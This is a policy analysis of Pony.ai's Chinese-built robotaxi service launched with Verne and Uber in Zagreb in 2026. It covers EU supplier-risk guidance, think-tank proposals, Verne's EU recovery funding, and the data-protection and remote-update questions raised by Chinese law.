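The vehicle assessment ends with 16 recommendations. The most important one for driving systems is that the Commission and the member states should find proportionate ways to reduce the EU's reliance on high-risk suppliers, especially for processing and decision-making systems, communication systems, and vehicle controls that can receive remote updates. Pony.ai's software is a processing and decision-making system, so it is among the products that concern the group most.

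The group also asks the Commission to write guidelines on where companies may store sensitive non-personal data, "based on reciprocity", and to reflect the findings in EU funding decisions. It says member states should have laws or policies that let them restrict or exclude high-risk suppliers in critical supply chains. They should also share information about incidents and encourage companies to use more than one supplier. Vehicle manufacturers should take the identified risks into account, secure their cloud systems better and tell customers more clearly what data their cars generate.

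For the meaning of "high-risk", the assessment refers to the Toolbox. A high-risk supplier is one that is likely to face interference from a state outside the EU. The Toolbox suggests that governments consider:

- how strong the supplier's links to a foreign government are, and who owns it;
- whether that country's laws lack democratic checks, or it has no security or data protection agreement with the EU;
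- whether the foreign government can put pressure on the supplier, for example because its factories are there;
- whether the supplier could withhold its products or deliver something unauthorised;
- how good its cybersecurity is, and how well it controls its own suppliers;
- whether the EU or a member state has publicly linked its home country to cyberattacks, or that country collects software flaws for use in attacks.

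BAIC is state-owned, so it clearly meets the ownership criterion. The questions about Chinese law and government pressure apply to Pony.ai as well, because it is based in China. But the criteria do not name any country or specify how many of them a supplier must meet, so each government has to make that judgement itself.

A government that followed the Toolbox would also have to decide whether the supply chain is critical before it excluded any supplier. For supply chains that are not critical, the Toolbox recommends only that governments limit the risk. A supplier is critical if a failure or manipulation of its products could seriously affect public safety or an essential service, for instance because many organisations depend on it and have no alternative. A few robotaxis in one city would probably be too few to meet this test, but Croatia could still decide that driving software is critical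 because it controls the vehicle.

The Toolbox therefore gave Croatia a reason to look closely at Pony.ai but did not require it to do so. The group plans to survey its members about a year after adoption on what they have done. Binding rules would need new legislation, and the Commission had proposed a framework for risky suppliers on 20 January in its revision of the Cybersecurity Act, according to the European Commission's *EU launches new toolbox to strengthen ICT supply chain security* (2026). Even without binding rules, the law firm Osborne Clarke advised businesses to map their dependence on suppliers and review their contracts in light of the assessment.

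### What three think tanks proposed

Around the same time, researchers at three European think tanks argued for stricter rules. They agreed that the EU does not check whether a supplier is trustworthy, but looked to different countries as models.

#### OSW: learn from China

In *Smartphones on Wheels*, Uznańska (2025), of the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw, recommends that the EU study how China protects itself. The paper draws on Chinese-language laws, standards and drafts, which show that Chinese authorities, like European ones, worry about remote takeover, recordings from inside the car, and data about sensitive places. China's standards administration describes the spread of foreign-made cars as a national security risk.

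In China, companies must store important data from cars within the country and need a security assessment from the Cyberspace Administration of China before they send any of it abroad. China also treats survey data as a state secret if it is accurate to within ten metres and covers a continuous area of more than 25 square kilometres, even outside military zones. A robotaxi's high-definition map of a large part of a city would easily meet this definition.

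Since 2024 China has also run a certification scheme for data security. Testers check, for example, whether a car obscures at least 90% of the faces and licence plates in its images before the images leave the vehicle. They also check that the car collects personal data from the cabin only if the driver allows it, and that its sensors record no more detail than necessary.

Participation is officially voluntary, but Tesla's experience suggests that foreign companies have good reason to take part. Local authorities kept Tesla's cars out of military compounds, some airports and places where Communist Party leaders were meeting. The company opened a data centre in Shanghai in 2021, but the restrictions continued. In April 2024 two of its models passed the tests, and Tesla said it had sought the certificate to gain access to more places.

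Chinese standards bodies have proposed a further safeguard, a button that switches off all outward-facing sensors, with an exterior light to show guards that they are off. This would suit a car with a human driver, but a robotaxi could not move without its sensors, so the equivalent would be a ban on entering sensitive areas.

Uznańska wants the EU to require an additional security certificate from carmakers. If member states cannot agree, she wants a smaller group of countries to go ahead with common standards. European governments could then answer Chinese complaints by pointing to China's own rules. Uznańska cites Lion Cage, a Norwegian project, as evidence that the risk is not just theoretical. The project found that about 90% of one Chinese electric car's outgoing communications went to China. This finding does not show what anyone did with the data.

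There are several objections, some of which Uznańska raises. Cars from every country can be hacked, so rules aimed only at China would leave much of the danger in place. If a few countries act alone, rules will differ across the EU's single market, and Brussels currently prefers to simplify regulation. Uznańska also presents certification as a possible "non-tariff barrier" that would help European industry, which would make it easier for China to dismiss the security argument as protectionism. Insurance Journal quoted the proposal as calling for particular scrutiny of manufacturers from outside the EU.

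A more basic difficulty is that China's certification tests how a car handles data, while the EU's experts ranked physical manipulation as a greater risk. A company could also pass all the Chinese tests and still send a harmful update later.

#### MERICS: close the gap in vehicle data

*Europe’s vehicle-data gap*, a comment by Chang for MERICS, a German research institute on China, focuses more on the imbalance between the two markets. European privacy law protects personal data but does not cover much of what a car records, such as traffic flows. Chinese carmakers can therefore move a good deal of data out of Europe, while foreign carmakers can move very little out of China.

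In China, Tesla has to use maps from Baidu and cannot take road data abroad, and the US government does not let it train its AI there. Chang argues that these restrictions make Tesla's driving software in China less capable than that of local rivals. Pony.ai does not face the same combination of restrictions in Europe.

The NIS Cooperation Group agrees with Chang about the gap in the law, but it describes the gap in almost the same words, so the two texts are probably not independent. The gap may be somewhat smaller than Chang suggests. Uznańska points out that the EU's Data Act already forbids companies to give foreign authorities non-personal data from connected products where this would break EU or national law. However, European authorities might not notice a breach, since many of them cannot check what a car transmits.

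Chang's argument also combines security with competition. Part of Tesla's disadvantage in China comes from US policy, and limits on data exports from Europe would not remove the rest. Such limits would make it harder to improve Chinese software with European data, which would help European competitors whether or not they improved security.

#### DGAP: copy the American rule

Weber and Pericàs Riera, writing for the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) in November 2025, want the EU to adopt a binding rule like the American one. The EU rule would restrict Chinese and Russian components in the parts of a car most exposed to sabotage and spying. They argue that technical standards are not enough because they apply regardless of a manufacturer's home country.

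They also want the EU to define the banned components more precisely than the United States did, to lower companies' costs. But they count driver aids and battery management among the systems the American rule covers, although its final version left both out. Their own proposal includes driver aids, so it would go further than the rule they want to copy. The German carmakers' association, the VDA, has asked for an exemption for simpler systems in which the driver stays in charge. Even with that exemption, a ban would cover Level 4 software such as Pony.ai's.

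Weber and Pericàs Riera expect industry to object that such rules would make it less competitive. German companies had just used this argument successfully against a law on human rights in supply chains. Governments would also struggle to agree, since Hungary and Spain are more relaxed about high-risk suppliers than Germany. Member states had also applied earlier EU advice on suppliers of 5G mobile networks inconsistently. That advice was voluntary, like the new Toolbox.

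A ban by country of origin would also do nothing about the 11 top risks that do not depend on a hostile state controlling a supplier. But it would address the risk of a coerced supplier more directly than certification, because no one would have to find a hidden function in the software.

Their most practical argument is about timing. The EU found it expensive to remove Chinese equipment from its mobile networks once operators had installed it, and Chinese suppliers did not yet have a comparable position in connected cars. This was especially true of Pony.ai, which had no paying passengers in Europe in early 2026. A ban then would have cost European operators little existing business, but would have left them fewer driving systems to choose from.

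## March and April 2026: the Zagreb agreement and the first paid rides

Pony.ai's cars were carrying paying passengers in Zagreb less than eight weeks after the EU published its risk assessment. Pony.ai, Uber and Verne announced their agreement on 26 March 2026, thirteen days before the service opened. They could start the service so soon because the cars were already being tested in the city.

### What the companies agreed

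The public terms come from a joint press release, *Verne, Pony.ai, and Uber Partner to Launch Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service*. The companies specify each partner's role but describe growth and investment only as plans and intentions.

Pony.ai supplies the driving system and BAIC builds the car, but the partners did not mention BAIC in their announcement. They called the cars "Pony.ai's robotaxis", although Verne owns the fleet, so it is unclear whether Verne gets them from Pony.ai or BAIC.

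Verne owns and runs the fleet, prepares each new market, leads the effort to get European regulatory approval, and coordinates the cars between its own app and Uber's. A Croatian company therefore deals with the authorities about Chinese technology. Verne also carries much of the risk. If a government later barred Pony.ai's software, Verne would own cars it could not use, and it would bear the whole loss unless the contract makes Pony.ai share it.

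Uber adds the rides to its network alongside Verne's own app. InsideEVs reported in March that passengers would need the Uber app, but the rides were first available on Verne's. Uber also "intends to invest in Verne" and to support its expansion as a strategic partner.

The three companies plan a fleet of "thousands of robotaxis over the next few years", starting in Zagreb and "potentially" expanding to other European cities and other markets. They gave no list of cities, no yearly targets and no figure for Zagreb. Pony.ai had taken nearly a decade to build its worldwide fleet of about 1,400.

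The companies did not disclose what Verne pays for the cars or the driving system, how the three divide the fares, or how large Uber's stake would be. They also did not say how long the agreement lasts, whether it is exclusive, or who pays after a crash. The Next Web reported that they declined to give a launch date. They said only that the service would start "soon", according to Insurance Journal's *Uber, Autonomous Mobility Firms to Launch Europe’s First Commercial Robotaxis* (2026).

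Companies usually keep such payment terms confidential, so outsiders cannot tell who gains or loses from the service. If Pony.ai takes a share of the fares, it earns almost nothing while rides are cheap. If it sells or leases the equipment at a fixed price, it has income from the first day and Verne bears the losses.

### The Arcfox Alpha T5 with Gen-7

The Alpha T5 is an electric crossover with a range of up to 273 miles (about 440 kilometres) on WLTP, Europe's standard test cycle, according to InsideEVs. Gasgoo (2025) reported that the robotaxi version was already running routinely in a 225-square-kilometre zone of Beijing. By October 2025 Pony.ai and BAIC had built 300 of these robotaxis.

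#### Sensors and computers

The car has 34 sensors. They include 14 cameras, nine lidar units and four radars (TechNode, 2025). The other seven are four microphones, two sensors that detect deep water and a set of collision sensors, which Pony.ai counts as one. The lidars are on the roof and sides, and the radars are at the front, the back and the two rear corners. Pony.ai gives a maximum range of 650 metres for the sensors as a whole and 300 metres for the radars. It has also developed a system to clean the sensors so that the robotaxi can keep working when rain and dirt cover them.

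One controller processes all this data. It contains four Orin chips from the American company Nvidia, according to Pony.ai's *Pony.ai Announces New Generation Autonomous Driving Compute Platform*. The "Chinese" system in Zagreb therefore depends on American processors, although Pony.ai designs the controller and writes the driving software. Using American chips does not change who can update that software.

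Pony.ai says all the parts are automotive-grade, meaning they meet carmakers' standards for heat, vibration and long service. Earlier robotaxis often used industrial computers and sensors that engineers added to finished cars. With Gen-7, the carmaker installs the equipment in the factory, which lowers the cost and makes the cars easier to build in large numbers.

#### Redundancy

The fallback modes in Pony.ai's Gen-7 cars depend on duplicate sensors, computers, power supplies and actuators. The processors check one another's results, and some of the software can move from the graphics processor to the central processor if an error occurs. If the main power supply fails, a backup keeps the computers running.

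Tiancheng Lou, Pony.ai's co-founder, wants backups of this kind to become standard in all Level 4 cars. They require a car built with spare steering, braking and power systems, and building it is a large part of what BAIC contributes.

These design details come from Pony.ai. They do not show how often parts fail, or whether one cause, such as a software error in both copies, could disable a system and its backup together.

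#### Cost

Pony.ai says the parts for its Gen-7 driving kit cost 70% less than those for the previous generation. The Robot Report wrote that computing became 80% cheaper and solid-state lidar 68% cheaper. Pony.ai did not publish the actual costs alongside these percentages.

In April 2025 Peng told reporters that the new robotaxis cost 20–30% less than Waymo's, again without giving exact figures. TechNode put the production cost of a Waymo robotaxi at $100,000 to $200,000. On that basis, a Pony.ai car would cost $70,000 to $160,000.

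A year later the company announced a much lower figure. It expects its 2027 robotaxi for the Chinese market to cost less than 230,000 yuan (a little over $30,000), including the car and the driving kit, according to *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis* (2026). That is less than the price of the cheapest Chinese-made Tesla Model 3. Either costs fell steeply within a year or the two comparisons used different bases.

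Neither figure shows what a car in Zagreb costs. The lower one is a forecast for China, and Pony.ai plans a separate overseas version of Gen-7 to suit foreign rules, roads and customers. Shipping, import duties and adaptation would also raise the price.

### How Verne came to use a Chinese car

Verne originally promised far more. In 2021 Mate Rimac appeared with Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and promised that robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals would drive around Zagreb by 2024. They were to reach Level 5, the highest level of automation, at which a car can drive itself anywhere at any time. The Recursive's *Will European Robotaxi Dream Survive Its Own Hype?* reports that the company later lowered the target to Level 4 and moved the launch to 2026.

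At the embarrassing unveiling of the two-seater in June 2024, Rimac called for the car to drive onto the stage, but it did not move, and a man with a joystick stood up in the front row. Many Croatians took this as proof that the project had no substance. But a remote-controlled show car was weak evidence about the driving software, which Verne did not intend to write itself.

That software was to be Mobileye Drive. The Recursive reports that Verne decided in 2025 to use an outside system, but Mobileye and Verne had announced their collaboration in February 2024, four months before the unveiling.

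By late 2025, Verne had built and tested 60 prototypes of its own vehicle and planned to start commercial service in spring 2026, according to Croatia Week's *Zagreb set for robotaxi launch in 2026 as 60 prototypes tested*. In December, Total Croatia News' *Robotaxis to Drive on Zagreb’s Roads Next Year?* (2025) forecast 100 robotaxis on the city's roads in 2026. Neither plan clearly involved a Chinese car.

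Verne has given no public reason for replacing Mobileye's system with Pony.ai's in its first service. When the agreement was announced, EVwire suspected that Verne was dropping Mobileye altogether, but called this a "gut feeling" and said there was no official information. In the film of his ride on 30 March, Pejković praised Pony.ai's system and called its staff good partners. He said that safety had to come first and that Verne could build "the car we presented" afterwards.

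Timing is the most likely reason. Verne had promised a service in spring 2026, but its own vehicle was still a prototype. The Arcfox was already in series production, and Pony.ai had already sold robotaxi rides in China.

The Arcfox also has a steering wheel. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Verne needed an operator on board to comply with local regulations. The operator has to be able to take over, which would have been difficult in a two-seater with no wheel or pedals, and would also have occupied one of its two seats. This explains the change of car, but not the change of self-driving supplier. Verne could have asked Mobileye to fit its system to a different vehicle, and nobody has said whether it tried.

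### The EU recovery money

Croatia awarded the project €179.5 million in state aid. EU countries need the European Commission's permission for such grants because public money can give one company an unfair advantage. The Commission approved the aid on 25 May 2023, according to *EU approves €179.5mn aid for Rimac Automobili's robo-taxi project* (Kadyrzhanova, 2023). Part of the money was to come from the Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU's pandemic recovery fund.

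The research and development grant went to Project 3 Mobility, the company now known as Verne. Lexxion's *A Research Project Based on Collaboration with a Research Organisation* notes that the founders set up the company specifically for this project. The public was therefore paying for the development of a new autonomous electric vehicle, from the concept to a complete and qualified system, rather than simply for a taxi service.

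According to IntelliNews' *Croatia's robotaxi project faces scrutiny over €89.7mn EU funding* (2026), by September 2026 Verne had received an advance of €89.7 million, half of its grant, and said it had raised more than €140 million from private investors. Reports about Rimac have included a similar-looking figure, €897 million, which was roughly what Croatia as a whole expected from the EU in one instalment of its recovery money. Verne's 60 prototypes fulfilled one of the conditions for that instalment.

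The Recursive wrote that critics had objected from the start that the government held no public tender. The government defended the project as a strategic national interest. The dispute sharpened as Verne kept missing its dates. The project was due to end on 31 March 2026, five days after the agreement with Pony.ai and Uber, and Verne asked for an extension to the end of August.

According to Verne, the authorities confirmed that it had delivered the required prototypes and finished testing them. Three targets were still open in September:

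- 50,000 free travel vouchers for people with disabilities;
- autonomous vehicles adapted for them;
- specialised infrastructure.

The project period ended on 30 August. Verne offered to return the advance if the final assessment found it had not met its obligations. Croatia's finance minister, Tomislav Ćorić, praised the idea behind the project but could not say whether the country could use any recovered money elsewhere, because the deadline for its recovery plan was also the end of August.

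On 29 September, the deadline, Verne filed its final claim and asked for no further money. *Tvrtka Vern Mate Rimca vraća sav dodijeljeni novac* (2026), from the public broadcaster HRT, reported that under the Croatian funding agency's interpretation of the rules, the company would have to return the whole €89.7 million. But *Verne predao završni zahtjev bez novih troškova* (2026), from the business newspaper Poslovni dnevnik, reported that the agency still had to decide how much Verne must repay. In mid-October Verne was still saying that it would return the money "if needed", according to tportal's *Verne* (2026).

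The Recursive's accusation that Verne took EU money for something it did not deliver is partly fair. The 60 prototypes exist, but the grant was supposed to produce a new vehicle ready for use, and the service that opened relies on a Chinese car and Chinese software. If Verne repays everything, the public will have lent the company a large sum for several years but will not have paid for the outcome.

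### The first paid rides

On 30 March, Pejković took what Verne describes as the first paid ride, and the service opened to others on 8 April. The following terms come from *Pony.ai Advances Global Deployment with Launch of Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service*, Claims Journal and Juurikas.

| Feature | At the launch |
|---|---|
| Area | About 90 square kilometres, including the wider city centre and the airport |
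| Hours | 7 a.m. to 9 p.m. every day |
| Fare | €1.99 for any ride, as a promotion |
| Passengers | Two at most, and no pets |
| Booking | Verne's app, for people accepted from a waiting list |
| Staff in the car | A trained operator on every ride |

Reports of the fleet's size differ slightly. Juurikas counted nine cars on the opening day, and a month later Claims Journal reported ten, while Verne told the German news agency DPA that it had been running 11 since 8 April. The companies may have counted spare cars differently or added cars after the launch. All three numbers are far below the 100 cars Croatian media had expected for the year.

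Pony.ai announced that "members of the public" could book rides, but few people in Zagreb could. Pejković told Claims Journal that about 300 people had access to the app in early May and another 4,000 were waiting. Verne chose the customers, who included people from outside the company and paid for their rides.

The fare was too low to cover the costs. On Pony.ai's busiest day in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, in March 2026, its cars averaged 25 rides each. At that rate, ten cars in Zagreb would have brought in a total of about €500 a day. From that, Verne would have had to pay for an operator in every car for up to 14 hours a day, charging, cleaning and the cars themselves.

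Pony.ai also earned about €2 per ride in Shenzhen on that record day, roughly the same as the promotional fare in Zagreb. In April, Zagreb therefore did not yet have the higher fares that are supposed to make Europe attractive to the company. The low price may have helped Verne find testers and gain experience, but it is weak evidence of what people would pay for a robotaxi in the long run.

#### What riders and reporters saw

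In Verne's film, Pejković orders a car in the app and it arrives within two minutes. Juurikas suspects the company had parked it nearby for the occasion. Pejković unlocks the doors with his phone. A screen in the back shows the vehicles and streets the sensors detect, and passengers can use it to adjust the air conditioning, call for support or ask the car to pull over.

The car obeyed the traffic lights and left room for a cyclist at a junction. Apart from the unnecessary braking that the operator reported, the main flaw was that passengers could get out only on the right, because Verne had locked the left door for safety.

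On a reporter's ride in May, described in Claims Journal, the car overtook slow vehicles and steered smoothly around a manhole. That ride and the abrupt stop on AFP's ride the same month suggest that the system could handle ordinary traffic and at least one dangerous moment without help.

These were only a few rides, one of which Verne filmed and chose to publish. Human drivers rarely have serious crashes, so a few successful trips cannot show whether the robotaxis are safer. An operator was also ready to take over on each ride. Figures on how often operators took over would be more informative, but neither Verne nor Pony.ai included any in its launch announcement.

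In the film, Pejković said of the system, "Lots to improve. A lot," although he saw a big difference from four or five months earlier, when testing began in Zagreb. Pony.ai tells investors that it can usually adapt its system to a new city in less than two weeks. If Pejković meant tests with Pony.ai's cars, Zagreb took much longer. That would not be surprising, because this was the company's first public service in Europe and it had to deal with different traffic rules and new authorities.

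### Was it Europe's first commercial robotaxi service?

Verne and Pony.ai both called the service Europe's first commercial robotaxi service, and most reporters repeated the claim. newmobility.news' *The robotaxi has arrived in Europe… if you live in Zagreb* (2026) called it accurate. DPA's *Croatia gets Europe's first commercial robotaxi service* (2026) made the claim in its headline but attributed it to the operators in the text.

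The earlier rental services from Elmo and Vay use remote drivers, so they are not robotaxis, and Pony.ai's own cars in Luxembourg were only being tested. Claims Journal noted that Waymo, the American market leader, was planning to start in London later in 2026, so Verne was only months ahead of it in Europe.

An earlier Russian service is a bigger problem for the claim. In 2023, the technology company Yandex began offering robotaxi rides in a district of Moscow, which is in Europe, for a small fixed fare and with a specialist on board. The Zagreb service was similar in these respects, so "first in the EU" would be a safer description.

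The service was "commercial" in the sense that customers paid for their rides, but they came from a waiting list, and their fares could not have covered the cost of the operators. Every car had a person behind the wheel in April, so DPA and IntelliNews were wrong to call the service "driverless".

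## The data and remote access behind a ride in Zagreb

Up to three companies may keep records of a single ride in Zagreb. Uber publishes a long privacy notice, so it is fairly clear what it collects from passengers. Much less is public about what happens to the cars' street recordings and who can change the cars' software, and these matter more for security.

### From booking to drop-off

Passengers who book through Uber give it their name, phone number, email address and payment method. The app also records the pick-up and drop-off addresses, time, distance and price of each trip. On ordinary trips, Uber tracks the driver's location and links it to the passenger's account, according to Uber's rider privacy notice (2026). If it does the same with robotaxis, it knows the route even when passengers refuse to share their phone's exact location.

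Uber keeps account details for as long as the account exists, and trip and location data for up to seven years. For users in the EU, an Uber company in Amsterdam and the American parent company are joint controllers, the legal term for those who together decide why and how to use personal data.

People who book through Verne's app deal with Verne instead. On the ride Verne filmed in March, the app matched Pejković with a car labelled V45, and he later shared the receipt, Juurikas reported. Verne can therefore tell which customer rode in which car. When a booking comes through Uber, Verne still has to know at least where to send the car. Uber lists "autonomous vehicle partners" among the companies it shares data with but does not name them or say what each receives, so passengers cannot tell from that list whether Pony.ai gets their name along with the destination.

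Uber tells passengers that it will collect video from cabin cameras whenever they ride in an autonomous vehicle. It may also record sound, for example when someone contacts customer support during the trip. Uber uses the recordings to enforce its rules, handle complaints and legal claims, and develop its products, including by training machine-learning models. It gives retention periods for most kinds of data but not for cabin recordings, which are covered only by its general rule of keeping data for as long as necessary.

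The notice covers Uber's autonomous rides in many countries. It does not establish which cabin cameras the Zagreb cars have, whether Verne or Pony.ai can watch the video, or what happens on rides that passengers book through Verne.

The car's exterior cameras film pedestrians, other drivers, number plates and buildings. Most of the people filmed have not booked a ride and have no contract with any of the companies. The car can combine these recordings with its laser scans, its position and the time. At the end of the ride, it shows passengers the view from its right-hand camera so they can check the road before getting out.

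A robotaxi's sensors produce far more data than a mobile connection can practically carry, so developers usually keep only selected recordings, such as those of unusual situations. Pony.ai's engineers need at least some of these recordings to look into reports like the one from the operator on the filmed ride, who said the car had slowed down too much. They have to be able to check what the system detected and why it braked.

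The cars also depend on a high-definition map. Alvarez reported that by September the fleet had driven more than 200,000 kilometres autonomously in a zone of just over 100 square kilometres. If Pony.ai uses these trips to update the map, it has a detailed and current record of much of the city. China treats precise survey data as a state secret when it covers more than about a quarter of that area.

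Uber's rules for a separate project suggest what developers want from street recordings. Human drivers film public roads with ordinary cars, and Uber shares the video with companies that develop self-driving systems. Uber does not blur faces, because eye contact or a turn of the head can help software predict whether a pedestrian will cross, according to its *Responsibly collecting roadway data*. It stores the European video on European servers but may give people in other countries access to it. These rules do not apply to robotaxi rides, so they do not show where recordings from Zagreb go.

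| Data from a Zagreb ride | Who holds it | Storage and access from outside the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Account, payment and trip details from Uber bookings | Uber; partners may receive some of it | An American company is one of two joint controllers |
| The same details from Verne bookings | Verne | Unclear |
| Cabin video and sound | Uber, for its own bookings; the roles of Verne and Pony.ai are unclear | Unclear |
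| Street images and laser scans | Unclear, though Pony.ai's system produces them | Unclear |
| High-definition map | Unclear, though Pony.ai's system uses it | Unclear |
| Driving logs and fault reports | Probably Pony.ai, at least in part | Unclear |

Pony.ai and Verne could fill most of these gaps. In *From China to Europe*, Pony.ai sets out the partners' roles but does not explain who receives the recordings. It planned to put its European data centre in Luxembourg, which it calls its European hub in *Pony.ai Europe Secures Luxembourg Robotaxi Testing Permit*. That plan does not establish whether the cars in Zagreb send their data there or whether staff in China can open it.

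Other companies have been more specific. In its *Privacy Policy* for test drives in Germany, the Volkswagen subsidiary MOIA names itself and the British company Wayve as joint controllers. It also discloses that Mobileye uses the recorded video for its own purposes. A similar statement for Zagreb would answer several open questions without revealing trade secrets.

### Who can change or stop a car

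Pony.ai writes the driving software, so new versions must come from it. It is not publicly known which country its engineers release them from, who holds the digital keys that the car uses to check an update, or whether Verne has to approve a version before the cars install it. Pony.ai does road tests before major updates and puts experienced safety operators in the cars when it first tries a new version. These precautions make accidental errors less likely, but Pony.ai carries them out itself.

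BAIC may have separate remote access to the car. The Arcfox is an ordinary electric car fitted with Pony.ai's equipment, and modern electric cars usually have their own software and data connection. The companies have not said whether BAIC's connection is still active in the Zagreb cars.

Outsiders would struggle to find out for themselves what data the Arcfox sends, as the Norwegian Lion Cage project shows. The project studied a Chinese electric car made by NIO and found that it sent most of its data to China. *Taking a Bigger Byte* (Miller, 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission, adds that the car kept transmitting even when it appeared to be switched off, and that it sent the driver's voice commands out of the vehicle. About 70% of its communications were encrypted, so the researchers could see where the data went but often not what it contained. The Arcfox is made by a different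 company, BAIC, and may behave differently.

Verne's own remote assistance team monitors the driverless rides but cannot drive the cars remotely. The team probably works in Croatia, since Verne is based in Zagreb, but the company has not said where. Pony.ai also has remote assistants for its fleets in China. It is unclear whether they can connect to a car in Zagreb, for instance when Verne's staff need technical help.

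A passenger can ask the car to pull over, a safety operator can brake, and remote staff can probably tell it to pull over, as they can in China. Verne can also keep its cars in the depot. The authorities could stop the whole fleet most simply by ordering Verne to withdraw it.

Cutting the data connection would stop uploads, remote help and further updates. It would be less reliable, though, because the car can drive without the internet and any harmful software already on board would keep working. Pony.ai's design also includes duplicate mobile connections, so removing one SIM card might not be enough to disconnect the car.

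In Miller's sabotage scenario, millions of cars stop at once and block roads in a crisis. Verne's fleet is too small to do that, but it could injure people. The same update process would also serve a much larger fleet if the companies reached the thousands of cars they plan.

### What European privacy law covers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about any identifiable person. This clearly includes a name with a trip history. Gasgoo's *Chinese Robotaxis Expand Overseas, Face Scrutiny from European Passengers* (2026), an article about Germany, notes that it also includes road images, number plates and the characteristics of pedestrians. Pedestrians whom the car films therefore have rights under the GDPR, as passengers do.

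Companies may send personal data out of the EU only if it remains protected. This is easiest when the European Commission has recognised the destination's privacy rules as adequate. American companies can join a recognised scheme, and Uber has done so, but the Commission has not recognised China. A company that regularly sends data to China will usually need standard contractual clauses, which are terms written by the Commission in which the recipient promises to protect the data.

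Such a contract does not bind the Chinese government. In Schrems II, a 2020 case about Facebook's data transfers to the United States, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that companies must also check whether the destination country's laws undermine the contract's protections. If they do, the company needs extra safeguards, such as encryption with a key that stays in Europe.

This works for a backup copy that nobody in China needs to read, but not for street images that engineers there have to look at or use to train software. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, has said that it cannot think of an effective technical measure for cases where the recipient needs readable data and local authorities have excessive powers. Consent offers little help either, because a passenger might agree to a transfer but nobody asks the pedestrians who appear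 in the images.

When someone in another country opens a file stored in Europe, that can also count as a transfer. In May 2025 Ireland's regulator fined TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, €530 million, mainly because staff in China could access European users' data and the company had not shown that the data was adequately protected. TikTok said it would appeal. Pony.ai would face the same difficulty if its engineers in Guangzhou opened a recording of a recognisable person in Zagreb, even if the file never left a European server.

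The rules also apply to American companies. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €290 million for sending drivers' data to the United States without proper safeguards. Uber said it would contest the decision.

Much of the data a robotaxi records is not personal, however. A map of lanes and kerbs or a record of a failing brake sensor does not identify anyone. Uber says the lidar and radar data from its filming project cannot identify people. The GDPR does not restrict exports of non-personal data, so Pony.ai could send a map of Zagreb to China without breaking the regulation.

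A driving log that contains the time and destination of a trip becomes personal data if someone can link it to a booking, so companies cannot avoid the GDPR just by calling the file technical. If they properly remove everything that points to a person, the GDPR no longer applies, even if the remaining data would interest a foreign army.

The EU's Data Act, which Uznańska cites as a partial safeguard, limits foreign governments' access to non-personal data. The duty to prevent such access falls on cloud providers and similar services, so the Act may not help if Pony.ai keeps the data on its own computers for its own use.

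Recent wars show why location data and street images can be valuable. Miller cites media reports that Israeli intelligence hacked traffic cameras in Iran to follow the country's leaders before striking them. Russian hackers also targeted 10,000 cameras at Ukraine's borders to track Western aid. Those cameras filmed fixed places continuously, while a small robotaxi fleet records only the streets it drives on. But a government that could give orders to the cars' supplier would not need to hack the cars to get their data.

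### What Chinese law could require

China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work and keep what they know about it secret. It also lets intelligence agencies request their help. The 2021 Data Security Law requires companies to cooperate when police or state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate crimes.

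*Europe needs swift action in regulating data-gathering smart cars* (Chang, 2024) argues that technology companies can do little to reject such requests and often fear retaliation if they try. The intelligence law requires agencies to act lawfully and respect people's rights, but it does not define how much help they may demand or give companies a clear way to challenge a request before an independent court.

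Lawyers disagree about whether the law applies outside China. The argument began over Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. In 2018 two lawyers from the Chinese firm Zhong Lun argued in a statement for Huawei that the law did not cover its foreign subsidiaries. They also said Chinese law did not let the government order the company to build hidden access into its equipment.

A year later the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling concluded that the law could apply to Chinese groups' subsidiaries anywhere, and to Chinese citizens living abroad. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, thought the Zhong Lun lawyers had missed the more important question of whether the law restrains the Chinese government in practice. He argued that it does so very little, so a company may have to comply whatever the text says.

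This dispute matters less for Pony.ai than it did for Huawei's foreign subsidiaries, because Pony.ai's managers run the company largely from China, where both sides agree that the law applies. If people there can open recordings from Zagreb or release an update, the authorities do not need the law to apply in Luxembourg. Whether the law applies abroad matters only if Pony.ai gives that access exclusively to staff in Europe.

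Beijing is not known to have made such a demand of Pony.ai. But the intelligence law also requires secrecy, so a denial from the company would not prove that it had received none. The law creates a possible route for interference, and Europeans have to judge how likely China is to use it.

China's data export rules restrict what companies can take out of the country and do not oblige Pony.ai to bring European recordings to China. The important data that companies may not freely export includes traffic patterns and video of a car's surroundings, and recent changes add data from research and manufacturing, according to Miller.

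The rules may still encourage Pony.ai to send European recordings to China. The company has collected most of its driving experience there, and Gasgoo notes that Chinese road data gives a system a foundation that must then be adapted to local signs, tram tracks and traffic rules. If the Chinese recordings cannot easily leave the country, it is simpler to combine them with the European ones in China. Pony.ai could instead train the basic software in China and adapt it in Europe, but it would need computers and engineers there. In 2021, its rival Momenta began investing in data centres, local companies and research teams for this kind of work.

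European regulators also have a harder time tracing data once it is in China. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations from giving data stored in the country to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without the government's approval. If Croatia's privacy regulator investigated what had happened to a recording, it might depend on permission from Beijing.

### Which safeguards would help

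#### European servers

Storing the data in Europe would keep it within reach of European regulators and make it harder for Chinese authorities to seize it directly. But people outside Europe could still log in to the servers. Chang gives the example of TikTok's Project Texas, which was supposed to keep American users' data in the United States. The project failed to reassure American politicians, especially after it emerged that engineers in Beijing still had access.

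A promise to store the data in Europe would therefore need to include limits on access from China and checks of the access records by someone outside Pony.ai. Even then, it would protect only the data, because an engineer who cannot see recordings from Zagreb may still be able to send the cars new software.

Keeping less data would reduce the risk further. Miller considers the danger from cabin sensors low if the car processes the data on board and deletes it quickly. The same could apply to many street images. Developers would lose some training material and would still need to keep recordings of crashes for investigators.

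Pony.ai's Shanghai and Guangzhou subsidiaries have certificates under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The certificates are some evidence that the subsidiaries have procedures against data theft and careless handling, but certification does not prevent a government from ordering an authorised employee to copy a file.

#### A local operator

Verne's role already provides some protection. Pony.ai may not need to know passengers' names, and Chinese staff do not have to give the cars everyday instructions. If something looked wrong, Verne could take the fleet off the road without asking Pony.ai.

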